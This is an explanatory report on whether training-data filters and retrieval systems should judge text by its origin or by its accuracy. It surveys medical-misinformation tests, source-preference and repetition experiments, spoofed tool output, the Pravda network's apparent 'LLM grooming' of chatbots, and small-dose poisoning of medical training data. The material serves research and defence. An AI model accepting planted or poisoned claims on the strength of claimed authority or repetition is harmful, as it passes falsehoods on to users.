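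Published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Mount Sinai's press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* also give 20 models. The press release may describe an earlier stage of the same study, since 3.4 million prompts divided evenly among 20 models would mean about 1.5 million for nine. The larger figures are probably the final ones.

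#### Source, style or the claim itself

Reuters summarised the result as showing that models are easier to fool when misinformation comes from a source that seems authoritative. That may be right, but the main comparison can't establish it, because the discharge notes and Reddit posts contained different claims. Many websites have probably debunked the common myths in the Reddit posts, so a model may have learned the corrections in training, whereas no corrections existed for the recommendations that researchers had just made up for the discharge notes. Each made-up recommendation also appeared among accurate statements about a real patient, which might make it harder to notice.

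The study's variations in wording are more informative, because researchers presented each claim both neutrally and with ten kinds of fallacious argument. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that most of these arguments made models less likely to accept the claim, but appeals to authority made them more likely to. This supports the idea that models respond to signs of expertise. But slippery slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to disaster, also increased acceptance, and they have nothing to do with a claim's source.

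A fairer comparison would put the same advice about cold milk into both a discharge note and a Reddit post. Researchers could also include true advice in each. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a model that accepts everything in hospital notes from one that has reasonably learned that such notes are usually right.

Larger models tended to accept less misinformation, with some exceptions. The test measured how models respond to text in their prompts, so it doesn't show what they would learn from training on the same notes. But developers train models on medical documents, and an altered discharge summary would probably pass any filter that selects for professional writing.

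### An experiment with four corpora

Each of these cases combines several factors. Bixonimania had a scholarly format, an invented origin and no competing account, and the hospital notes differed from the Reddit posts in style and content. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that independently varies filtering by origin and by truth, then measures which claims the resulting models present as true. Such an experiment would need four corpora: one with neither filter, one filtered only by origin, one filtered only by truth and one filtered by both.

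Researchers could start with 1,000 obscure but checkable facts, such as where a minor scientist was born. They would write 100 pages about each fact, half in the style and under the web addresses of established publishers and half as pages from little-known sites. If 10% of the pages attributed to established publishers and 30% of the others gave a false answer, the overall rate of false answers would be 20%.

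The origin filter would remove every page from a little-known site, and the truth filter would remove every page with a false answer. To keep the size and topics constant, researchers would replace each removed page with a passing page of similar length about the same fact. The truth filter's replacements would also have to come from the same kind of site as the originals, so that this filter doesn't change the mix of sources. All four corpora would include the same background text, enough for a model to learn ordinary language.

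| Corpus | Pages from established publishers | Pages with a false answer | False beliefs (invented result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 20% | 24% |
| Origin filter only | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| Truth filter only | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Both filters | 100% | 0% | 5% |

Researchers would train a model from scratch on each corpus, repeat each run several times to measure chance variation, and test the models' beliefs about every fact. The last column shows one possible result. A few false beliefs remain even without false pages, because models sometimes guess wrong.

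With these invented numbers, the origin filter reduces false beliefs by 7 percentage points if the claims aren't checked and has no effect if they are. That would mean origin was useful only as a rough substitute for accuracy. If training with both filters worked better than training with the truth filter alone, established sources would be helping in some other way, perhaps by stating facts more clearly.

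Comparing the first two corpora can't show whether a model gives established sources more weight, because the second also has fewer false pages. A fifth corpus containing only established publishers' pages, 20% of them false, could settle this. If a model trained on it learned as many false claims as the model trained on unfiltered data, the origin filter's benefit would come entirely from removing errors.

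The false answers should also vary in how much they agree with each other. For half of the facts, every false page could give the same wrong birthplace, and for the other half, each false page could give a different one. Krestnikov's results suggest that the matching errors would do more damage. Some facts should have mostly false pages, since a model that repeats the most common answer would otherwise get nearly everything right.

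Researchers should count how often each model gives the true answer as well as the false one. A filter that removed every page about bixonimania would keep a model from presenting the disease as real, but the model would also be unable to tell a worried user that somebody made it up.

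## How retrieval systems treat citation and source as signs of truth

A retrieval system can name the documents behind its answer, which a model answering from its weights normally can't do. A reader can then check whether a document contains the claim, but the claim may still be false. When retrieved documents disagree, a model may follow one because its source has an official-sounding name or because its claim is repeated.

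### What a citation can establish

Suppose a chatbot gives the usual dose of a medicine and links to a journal article. The article may not exist, because models sometimes invent references. If it does exist, it may give a different dose, or it may give the same dose and be wrong.

| Does the article exist? | Does it support the answer? | Is it right about the dose? | What a reader finds by checking |
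|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | The link leads nowhere, although the answer may still be true |
| Yes | No | Yes | The article gives another dose, so the reader can correct the answer |
| Yes | Yes | No | The article confirms a wrong answer |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The article confirms a right answer |

The last two rows look identical to someone who checks only the citation. A chatbot that cited the peer-reviewed Cureus article on bixonimania would have belonged in the third row.

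Software can follow a link to check whether a cited article exists, and a person or a language model can compare the article with the claim that cites it to check whether the article supports the claim. But checking whether the article is right requires evidence from outside it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, proposed a widely used definition of support called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). An evaluator first decides whether a statement is clear enough to understand in context, then puts "According to this document" in front of it and judges whether the result is correct. "According to this article, the usual dose is 20 mg" is correct if the article says so, even if 20 mg is a dangerous dose.

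Newer benchmarks require more detailed citations but still compare answers only with the supplied documents. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) introduces a dataset that links every sentence of an answer to the exact source sentences behind it. Each link is labelled "quotation" for copied wording, "compression" for a summary, or "inference" for a conclusion that follows from the source but isn't stated in it. Wei and colleagues call these links provenance, although they record only where the answer came from, not where the document came from.

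Experts checked that each sentence followed from its cited sources and removed examples that contradicted the documents. This is a strict test of support, but it would also exclude an answer that used outside knowledge to correct a mistake in a document.

Wei and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write answers and links together. Its links scored 51.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference links, compared with 42.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for GPT-5, neither of which had been trained on the dataset. The new model scored 92.4 when the test required only the right document, and not the exact sentence or type of link.

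A language model acting as judge rated the model's links an average of 4.43 out of 5 for quotations, 2.45 for summaries and 1.40 for inferences. Citations were therefore least dependable for inferences, which are the hardest sentences for a reader to check.

Wei and colleagues list dependence on search as one of the method's limitations, because the model can't produce valid links if the retrieved documents contain nothing relevant. But if a relevant document contains a false claim, an answer could repeat the claim, link it to the right sentence and get full marks.

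### Tracing answers to invented articles

A model that answers from its weights gives no links, but researchers can try to work out afterwards which training documents an answer came from. To test this, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, used language models to write 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist, then removed any whose titles seemed to match something real.

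Li and colleagues further trained nine open models on these articles and asked each model short questions about them. The tracing software was given each answer and had to rank the documents most likely to have supplied it. To make this harder, they added decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts that answered the questions. Software that relied only on text similarity would tend to choose the decoys.

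The best method placed a correct source among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search. These averages include questions that the researchers disguised, for example by adding irrelevant text. Tracing is therefore still unreliable, even in a collection far smaller than a web corpus.

Even if the software had scored 100% by linking every answer to an article, none of the answers would have been true, because the articles were about things that don't exist.

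### Which source wins when documents disagree

A search often returns documents that contradict one another, and the model has to choose between them or report the disagreement. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024), an early study of this problem, found that a page's relevance to the question mattered a great deal, while scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference.

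Wan and colleagues studied the content and style of evidence, but not its source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the source and kept the evidence the same. They gave a model two tables about a fictional person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which version was correct. One table might come from the civil registry of an invented town and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505.

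Because the people and the sources were invented, the model couldn't have learned the answer in training. Schuster and colleagues created 7,440 pairs of this kind and showed each in both orders to 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They measured the effect of the sources as

preference for source X = P(X's answer | tables with sources) − P(X's answer | tables without sources)

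For example, a model might give an answer a probability of 50% without sources. If the probability rises to 65% when the registry supports the answer and the social media user contradicts it, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, again treating popularity as a sign of accuracy.

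The ranking is a reasonable starting point, since a real civil registry probably has a much better record on birth dates than a random social media account. But none of these invented sources had a track record, so the models could respond only to their names and descriptions. The experiment also had no correct answer, so it can't show whether following the ranking would make a model more accurate.

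Schuster and colleagues added the option of saying that the question had no clear answer, which would have been a natural response. Most models assigned this option a low probability, and adding sources usually changed that probability only slightly.

Asking a model which source it considers more credible doesn't reliably predict its behaviour either. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their choices between tables in 195 combinations of model and source. In 139, the stated preference pointed the same way as the choices but was significantly stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way.

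#### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether models would favor a less preferred source when it outnumbered the preferred one. They set one government table against the social media version in three layouts. The results table shows how far each layout moved the models, on average, from their original preference.

| How the social media version appeared | Average change |
|---|---|
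| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table with both users' names above it | 6.2 points |

Every model switched from the government's version to the social media version when the social media table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. The models still preferred the government's version when a single table had both users' names above it.

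A second copy adds no evidence, as when the harbour official copied a colleague's letter. Yet the models responded much more to the amount of repeated text than to the number of sources it came from.

A retrieval system can easily create this situation by returning several copies of one syndicated article. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition affect the answer. These instructions reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

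#### Training a model to discount copies

The proposed remedy starts with two copies of the same small model, Gemma 3 4B. One stays fixed and receives pairs of conflicting tables, with each table appearing once. The other receives the same pairs with one table repeated, and is trained to give the same probabilities as the fixed copy. Its training also includes pairs without repetition, so that it keeps its original preferences.

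Schuster and colleagues trained the model on newspapers and named individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, using different fictional subjects. They also instructed it to consider the credibility of the sources. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 |
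| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the comparison with no source, the remedy removed 79.2% of the repetition effect and kept 72.5% of the original preference. These are large improvements, but Schuster and colleagues tested the remedy on only one small model and with multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked in their experiment, although duplicates would be harder to remove from real documents that repeat a claim in different words.

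The training also makes a model respond more similarly whether two agreeing users appear in separate tables or above one table, but it doesn't teach the model to tell whether the users checked the facts independently or copied each other.

#### When the model already knows the answer

Tests that use invented facts can't show whether what a model learned in training protects it from misleading sources. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used questions about real facts that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then gave the model a misleading passage from a source with low, medium or high authority, ranging from friends to academic papers.

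Accuracy fell for all four models tested, and it fell further when the misleading source was more authoritative. The size of the drop also depended on how well a model answered questions about related facts. For instance, the accuracy of a version of Qwen3 fell to 75.2% on facts for which it answered the related questions poorly, and to 85.4% on those for which it answered them well. When Xu and colleagues asked it to reconsider, the figures rose to 84.1% and 90.2%. A model that answers a question consistently without documents may therefore still change its answer when given retrieved ones.

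### Claims of origin in text that anyone can write

A model can respond to a source's name only if it can see one, and usually that name is just more text. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of provenance:

- Claimed provenance is what a message says about its own origin, such as "my calculator showed 137".
- Role-based provenance is the message's position in the conversation, such as the slot where software normally puts a tool's output.
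- Authenticated provenance is an origin that something outside the text has established.

Text alone can't establish its own origin. The same words could come from a real calculator or from a user imitating one. A model that sees only the words can't treat the two cases differently, so any extra trust it gives the calculator also goes to the imitator. The same argument applies to a role if an outsider can insert text under it. When a search tool fetches a web page, for example, the page's author has written part of the tool's output.

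The solution is a check that the writer can't imitate. Kawada and Kellis suggest a message authentication code, which resembles a digital signature but uses a secret key shared by the tool and the checking software. The software verifies the code before passing the message on. Someone without the key can copy the calculator's wording but can't produce a valid code for a new message.

#### How much a claimed source matters

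Kawada and Kellis studied how the apparent origin of information affects 12 open models, using more than ten million trials. In the arithmetic tests, a model saw a proposed answer, such as 137, before solving a problem like 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. All nine models in these tests adopted wrong answers more often when the answers appeared as a tool's output than when a user supplied them.

Every model was more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", even though the user gave no evidence that a calculator existed. The median difference was about 18 percentage points. On some tasks outside arithmetic, attributing the answer to a tool had no effect or the opposite effect, so how much models trust tools depends on the task.

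A proposed answer also weakened a model's confidence in its own. Under Bayes' rule, the original odds carry over in full before new evidence changes them. Kawada and Kellis found that the models behaved more like this:

odds afterwards = (odds beforehand)^w × strength of the new evidence

A perfect Bayesian would have w = 1, but the nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model's initial odds are 20 to 1 for 127 over 137, and a message supports 137 with a likelihood ratio of 10. By Bayes' rule, the odds should still be 2 to 1 for 127. With w = 0.4, the initial odds shrink to about 3.3 to 1, and the message shifts them to about 3 to 1 for 137.

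In every model, w was lower for tool outputs than for user messages. An answer that appeared to come from a tool therefore received more weight, and the model's own answer received less.

The model was especially likely to accept wrong answers it was already prone to giving. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common mistake in 65% of trials, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers. This could be a problem when models retrieve AI-written pages, because a page written by a similar model may contain the errors that the reading model is most likely to accept.

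Kawada and Kellis found a smaller effect from repetition than Schuster and colleagues did. When the same tool message appeared twice, the models largely discounted the second copy. The tasks were very different, since the models doing arithmetic could work out their own answers, while the models reading about invented people had only the tables. It is unclear whether that explains the disagreement.

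#### Adopting answers that the models had rejected

Checking a proposed answer should help if the model uses the result. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution can be difficult, but checking one only requires going through the conditions.

Researchers asked each of 12 models to judge 2,287 invalid puzzle solutions and let it show its work. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of the solutions, and the other rejected 73%. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to solve the puzzles and offered the same invalid solutions as suggestions. The models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected as judges, including Qwen3-32B, which had rejected all of them and adopted all of them.

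The rejection rates may overstate how well the models check solutions, because this version of the test contained no valid solutions and a model could have scored 100% by rejecting everything. In another test, the models checked individual conditions in both valid and invalid solutions. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, where guessing would give 50%. Most could therefore do some real checking, though not all did it well.

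The same problem appeared in science tasks, such as analysing electrical circuits and identifying genes in DNA sequences. In 18 combinations of model and task with usable checking results, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. The rate was above 80% in 13 of those combinations. On some of these tasks, more reasoning helped Gemma 4 31B, whose adoption rate fell from 45% when it wrote relatively little to 21% when it wrote the most. Most of the other models wrote very little before answering.

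These were open models working on artificial problems, so the rates may not apply to stronger systems that reason at length. But the results show that a developer can't assume a model will use a check just because it can perform one. A safer design would run the check separately and have ordinary software discard any answer that fails.

Authentication only protects against impersonation. If a bug makes a calculator wrongly report 137, its message authentication code will still be valid, and the model may be even more likely to accept the error.

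### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over false sources in chatbots concerns Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a Moscow-based network of websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network had about 150 sites, which republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing their own. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions.

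In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". It could work by getting false articles into training data or into the search results that a chatbot reads before it answers.

#### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots the following month. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of responses repeated a claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation, and 18.2% were inconclusive.

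NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, so it may benefit if AI companies worry about which sites their chatbots use. That is a reason to examine its methods, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

One statement in NewsGuard's summary goes beyond the evidence. Sadeghi and Blachez say that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that these are now part of what Western AI systems produce. An audit of chatbots' answers can show that the chatbots repeat some of the network's claims, but not that they have absorbed millions of its articles.

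#### A second audit and the data-void explanation

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited one to support a false claim.

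At most four of the 21 false responses therefore relied openly on the network. The others may have drawn on other websites or the model's training, or contained details the model invented. Since Pravda mainly republishes other outlets' stories, a false claim can also reach a chatbot directly from the original outlet.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the citations to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If somebody asks about an obscure story that only Pravda sites carry, a search engine has few other pages to offer. The pattern of citations fits this explanation:

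| Type of question | Questions | Responses | Responses citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

If the network had influenced chatbots generally, Alyukov and colleagues would have expected citations across all three types. But only three questions were broad, and reliable articles that debunk a claim could hide the network's influence on those questions.

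Both explanations can be true, because a group could deliberately publish on subjects that reliable outlets ignore. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they doubt that Pravda does it, since its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other outlets cover the subject. Bulk publishing could still fill many data voids by accident, and the publisher's intention makes little difference to someone reading the chatbot's answer.

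#### Why the rates differ

The audits covered different chatbots and asked different questions. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them or its full coding rules, and for grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The last criticism is hard to assess because the breakdown reported by The Decoder has a separate category for responses that identified disinformation.

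The second audit also has a small effective sample. Its 416 responses cover only 52 combinations of question and chatbot, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same kind of answer each time. A different set of 13 questions could have produced a noticeably different rate. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter these claims, because both audits deliberately asked about known falsehoods.

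A count of false answers can also miss misleading ones. In 30 responses, a chatbot cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim. About two-thirds of these responses described the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation, while the rest presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". In the latter group, the citation is real and supports the statement that reports conflict, but a reader could easily conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced.

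#### Later checks and the route through Wikipedia

Later evidence is more limited. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two false claims identified by NewsGuard and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). The claims were that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had banned the social network Truth Social. The result is encouraging, but the author calls the test anecdotal, and fact-checkers had already had months to fill the data voids around these claims.

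*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examines the broader problem of chatbots using Russian state media as a source. Blocking only the Pravda sites wouldn't solve that problem, because the original outlets would remain available.

None of these tests can show how much the network has affected training, because most of the chatbots could search the web, as with bixonimania. An effect on training is plausible, since Slocum and colleagues' models came to treat false claims as true after fine-tuning on a few thousand consistent documents. But those documents made up half of the fine-tuning data, whereas Pravda's articles would be a tiny part of a web corpus and would compete with accurate reporting on many subjects.

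The network's claims can also reach a model through sources with better reputations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites, which may let material from sanctioned Russian outlets back in under another name. Those citations could also affect filtering. Meta's filter for the first LLaMA model learned from pages that Wikipedia cites, so a developer using the same method today might train a filter to treat Pravda articles as good examples.

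## Checking claims and recording accuracy apart from origin

Nobody can check every claim in a web corpus, but developers can check some kinds well, including arithmetic, basic medical facts and passages that an official body has since corrected. They can also estimate how often a source is wrong by checking a sample. The results are most useful if developers store them separately from information about origin. Neither US security guidance nor the EU's AI Act clearly recommends or requires this separation.

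### A small dose of medical misinformation

In Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported that a tiny amount of false text in training data can damage a model. They replaced some of the text in the Pile, a public corpus that includes medical literature, with AI-written medical misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) amounted to about 2,000 articles about vaccines. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that models trained on the altered text gave 4.8% more harmful completions to adversarial prompts.

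That is a modest increase, and counting harmful completions does not test what a model believes. But false documents made up half of Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning data, whereas Alber and colleagues diluted theirs 100,000 to one and still found an effect.

The altered models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, which can miss errors about a single topic. If a test of 1,000 questions includes five about vaccines, and a model gets one more of them wrong, its score falls by 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

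Alber and colleagues also built a check that uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Like the triples in Knowledge-Based Trust, these links capture only simple facts. The check compares the relationships in a model's answer with those in the graph. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of harmful passages, and about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful. NYU Langone, where the team works, says the check runs in near-real time on consumer hardware.

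The check screens a model's answers, not its training text. Running it on a corpus would be harder because most medical text isn't harmful. If half of the passages in the simulation were harmful, the software wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a corpus where only 1% of passages are harmful, about 96% of the flagged passages would be harmless.

### Checking claims at corpus scale

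People can't do this work alone. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of AI fact-checking, estimates that the world's 400 or so fact-checking organisations produce about 110,000 checks a year. Alber and colleagues took 24 hours to generate 150,000 medical articles for their experiment.

*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to annotate part of a large corpus. For each document, the model counted the incorrect factual claims, the reasoning steps and how many of those steps were invalid. An AI agent then wrote rules for selecting documents, trained a small model on each selection and used the results to improve the rules.

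The agent's best rule using these three counts produced a model that needed 0.95021 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, compared with 0.95181 for random selection. That was the best result for any group of features, but the improvement is less than 0.2%, and simple measures such as document length and repetition did nearly as well. The experiment can't show whether the count of false claims helped, because the agent had all three counts at once. Predicting text slightly better also doesn't make a model more truthful. Meng and colleagues describe the cost of the annotations as "non-trivial", and the rules they tested on larger models didn't use the annotations.

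Mathematics is easier to check because a checker can redo the calculation. *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a model specialised in mathematics, estimates the fraction of the model's training documents that contained clear errors. It also assesses the reference answers in the question-and-answer material, which made up 46% of the corpus.

Estimating a source's error rate takes much less work than finding every error. If a source is wrong 5% of the time, checking 400 randomly chosen claims would normally give an estimate between 3% and 7%. A developer could do this for the few hundred websites that supply the most text. This would establish a track record for each site but leave nearly all the individual errors in place.

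#### Contradictions in Wikipedia

A checker can also look for claims that conflict with other parts of the same corpus. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that takes a statement from Wikipedia, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that contradict it, and explains any conflict to a human reviewer. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the title to 1492, the year of his birth.

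CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, and people confirmed that 23 (3.3% of the 700) contradicted something else in Wikipedia. The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. On a harder set of facts, it gave a contradicted fact a higher score than an uncontradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked better as an assistant, helping eight experienced editors find 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour than they did with their usual tools.

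A contradiction shows that at least one passage is wrong, but someone still has to find out which. Looking for contradictions also can't detect false passages that agree with each other.

Wikipedia's contradictions also affect the tests used to evaluate fact-checkers. The FEVEROUS dataset pairs claims with verdicts based on Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims it marks as supported conflict with another Wikipedia passage. If that other passage is the more accurate one, a checker that relies on it could be scored as wrong.

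#### Errors that publishers have corrected

The easiest errors to check for are those that the responsible institution has already admitted. When the EU finds an error in a published law, it issues a corrigendum, a notice of what the text should say, and leaves the original publication unchanged. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports that in a dataset of EU law for training models, 1,989 of the 2,082 corrected passages that Gracia could test (95.5%) still had the error.

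One corrigendum corrects the French version of a 2002 directive on working time in road transport. The uncorrected text requires employers to keep records for "at least one year", and the corrigendum changes this to two. The uncorrected page is authentic, unaltered and from the most authoritative source possible, so it would pass a hash check, a signature check and a check against any list of approved websites.

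Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious corrected errors, without giving them any documents. When a model committed to one version, it was wrong 45% of the time (57 of 127 answers). This doesn't prove that the errors came from the datasets, and a separate test for such a connection found no link. The results are also limited because a single AI model did almost all the reading and judging, and a law student reviewed only selected examples.

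#### Rewriting false sentences

A model could also correct a false sentence instead of flagging it. *CECOR* (2026) describes small models trained to do this. One with three billion parameters scored 72.65 for keeping, adding and deleting the right words, just above GPT-4o's 71.71. But leaving the text unchanged scored 56.12, because most words in a false sentence need no correction. On another measure, which appears to be a rating by a GPT model, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and the small model 0.49. Rewriting also destroys the document's integrity, so a curator who tries it should keep the original.

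### Objections to filtering for truth

Some claims are disputed among experts, and others go out of date. A filter that allows only one right answer could remove one side of an honest disagreement, or reject a 2019 article for naming the mayor at the time. A checker should therefore be able to mark a claim as contested, or as true on a certain date, as well as true or false, and can leave most opinions alone. But hard cases don't justify continuing to train a model on a drug dose that every reference book contradicts.

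Someone also has to decide what counts as false, and that power is easy to abuse. A government or company could remove an embarrassing truth from every model trained on a corpus. But curators already have much of this power because they choose the quality filters. A quality score gives outsiders nothing specific to dispute, whereas with a claim check, curators can list the claim and the evidence. Developers can reduce the danger further by starting with calculations that anyone can repeat and errors that publishers have admitted. Most politically disputed claims would then go unfiltered, which is probably better than letting a developer settle them.

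The objection that AI checkers share other models' mistakes is harder to answer. A checker that learned a myth in training may pass pages that repeat it and flag pages that correct it, much as a model in Kawada and Kellis's tests favoured its own usual mistakes. Hohensinner and colleagues also warn that using a model with undisclosed training data to filter other data may introduce new problems. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* reports particular weaknesses on factual statements and on languages poorly represented in training data.

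Evidence from outside the model helps in checking claims. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which established drug-interaction software found 280 relevant interactions and GPT-4, now an old model, found 80. But a checker can still misread its evidence. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested two models that judge whether a Wikipedia page supports a claim about a person, and the models agreed with human labels 83.1% and 84.3% of the time. True claims that the page doesn't mention also fail such a test.

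The consequences depend heavily on the checker's accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and the checker is equally accurate on true and false ones.

| Checker's accuracy | False claims removed | True claims removed | False share of what remains | Chance that a document with 20 true claims passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 84 | 144 | 2.1% | 3% |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 0.1% | 82% |

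The 84% checker makes the remaining text much more accurate, but it removes more true claims than false ones. If a single flag disqualified a document, almost no long documents would remain. The last column assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. Current models are probably better than those in that test, but developers would need to measure their accuracy on each kind of claim, using human labels.

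False text can be useful in training data. Most novels are fiction, historians need the forged Donation of Constantine, and a model can't warn anyone about the made-up disease bixonimania unless its training data mentions it. These uses are a strong reason not to delete every false sentence, but the sentences can still be recorded as false. To do that, a checker has to distinguish between asserting a claim, reporting that someone else made it, and openly inventing it as fiction. Models will sometimes get this wrong, especially with satire.

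### Deleting, down-weighting and labelling

Deletion is the simplest response and works best for documents with no other useful content, such as an advertisement for a fake cure. It discards useful text when only one sentence is wrong, as in the Cureus study that mentioned bixonimania. If the checker was wrong, deletion also keeps a true claim out of the training data.

Down-weighting means showing the model a doubtful document less often. This suits uncertain verdicts, because a mistake by the checker does less harm. But it works only if the data also contains accurate pages. Suppose 60 pages give a false answer and 40 give the true one. If the developer includes only a quarter of the false pages, their share falls from 60% to 27%. If there are no accurate pages, as with the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues describe, every remaining page is still false.

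Labelling keeps the text and attaches the result of the accuracy check. Gracia's study tested this, though only in prompts. Each of the five models received the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side and had to identify which applied.

| Information in the prompt | Correct version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages, with the name of the law | 53.4% |
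| The same, with each passage's date and a label saying which was the corrigendum | 92.9% |

Naming the law made no difference because both versions came from it. The label had to show which text replaced the other. With the full label, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time, but the task was easy because the prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum.

It is unclear whether such a label would work in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random tags suggests it could, but only if the labels predict something in the rest of the data. A label at the top of a page could also disappear when software splits the page into passages. Until someone compares the three methods on the same false claims, a sensible policy would be to delete worthless documents, down-weight doubtful ones and label those with a known correction.

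### The Admiralty code

All three methods require a record of what the checker found. Intelligence agencies have long kept such records separate from their judgments about sources. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a system for this during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

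| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgment, not that the source is unreliable or the claim is probably false. Curators are in that position with most web pages. The anonymous 4chan proof would be F1, because nobody knows the author but mathematicians have confirmed the result. If the Sun-Times is usually reliable, its reading list would have been B6 before anyone looked up the books and B5 afterwards.

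In practice, the two grades tend to correspond. Baker and colleagues (1968) found that analysts most often chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, a pattern Irwin and Mandel (2019) also discuss in their review of the code. Miron and colleagues (1978) found signs that analysts use the source's grade as a clue to the information's grade.

Some correlation between the two grades is reasonable, since reliable sources are right more often. But if an analyst grades information as credible only because of who supplied it, a reader who treats the grades as separate evidence will be too confident. The reader will be counting the same evidence twice, as with the harbour official who copied a colleague's letter.

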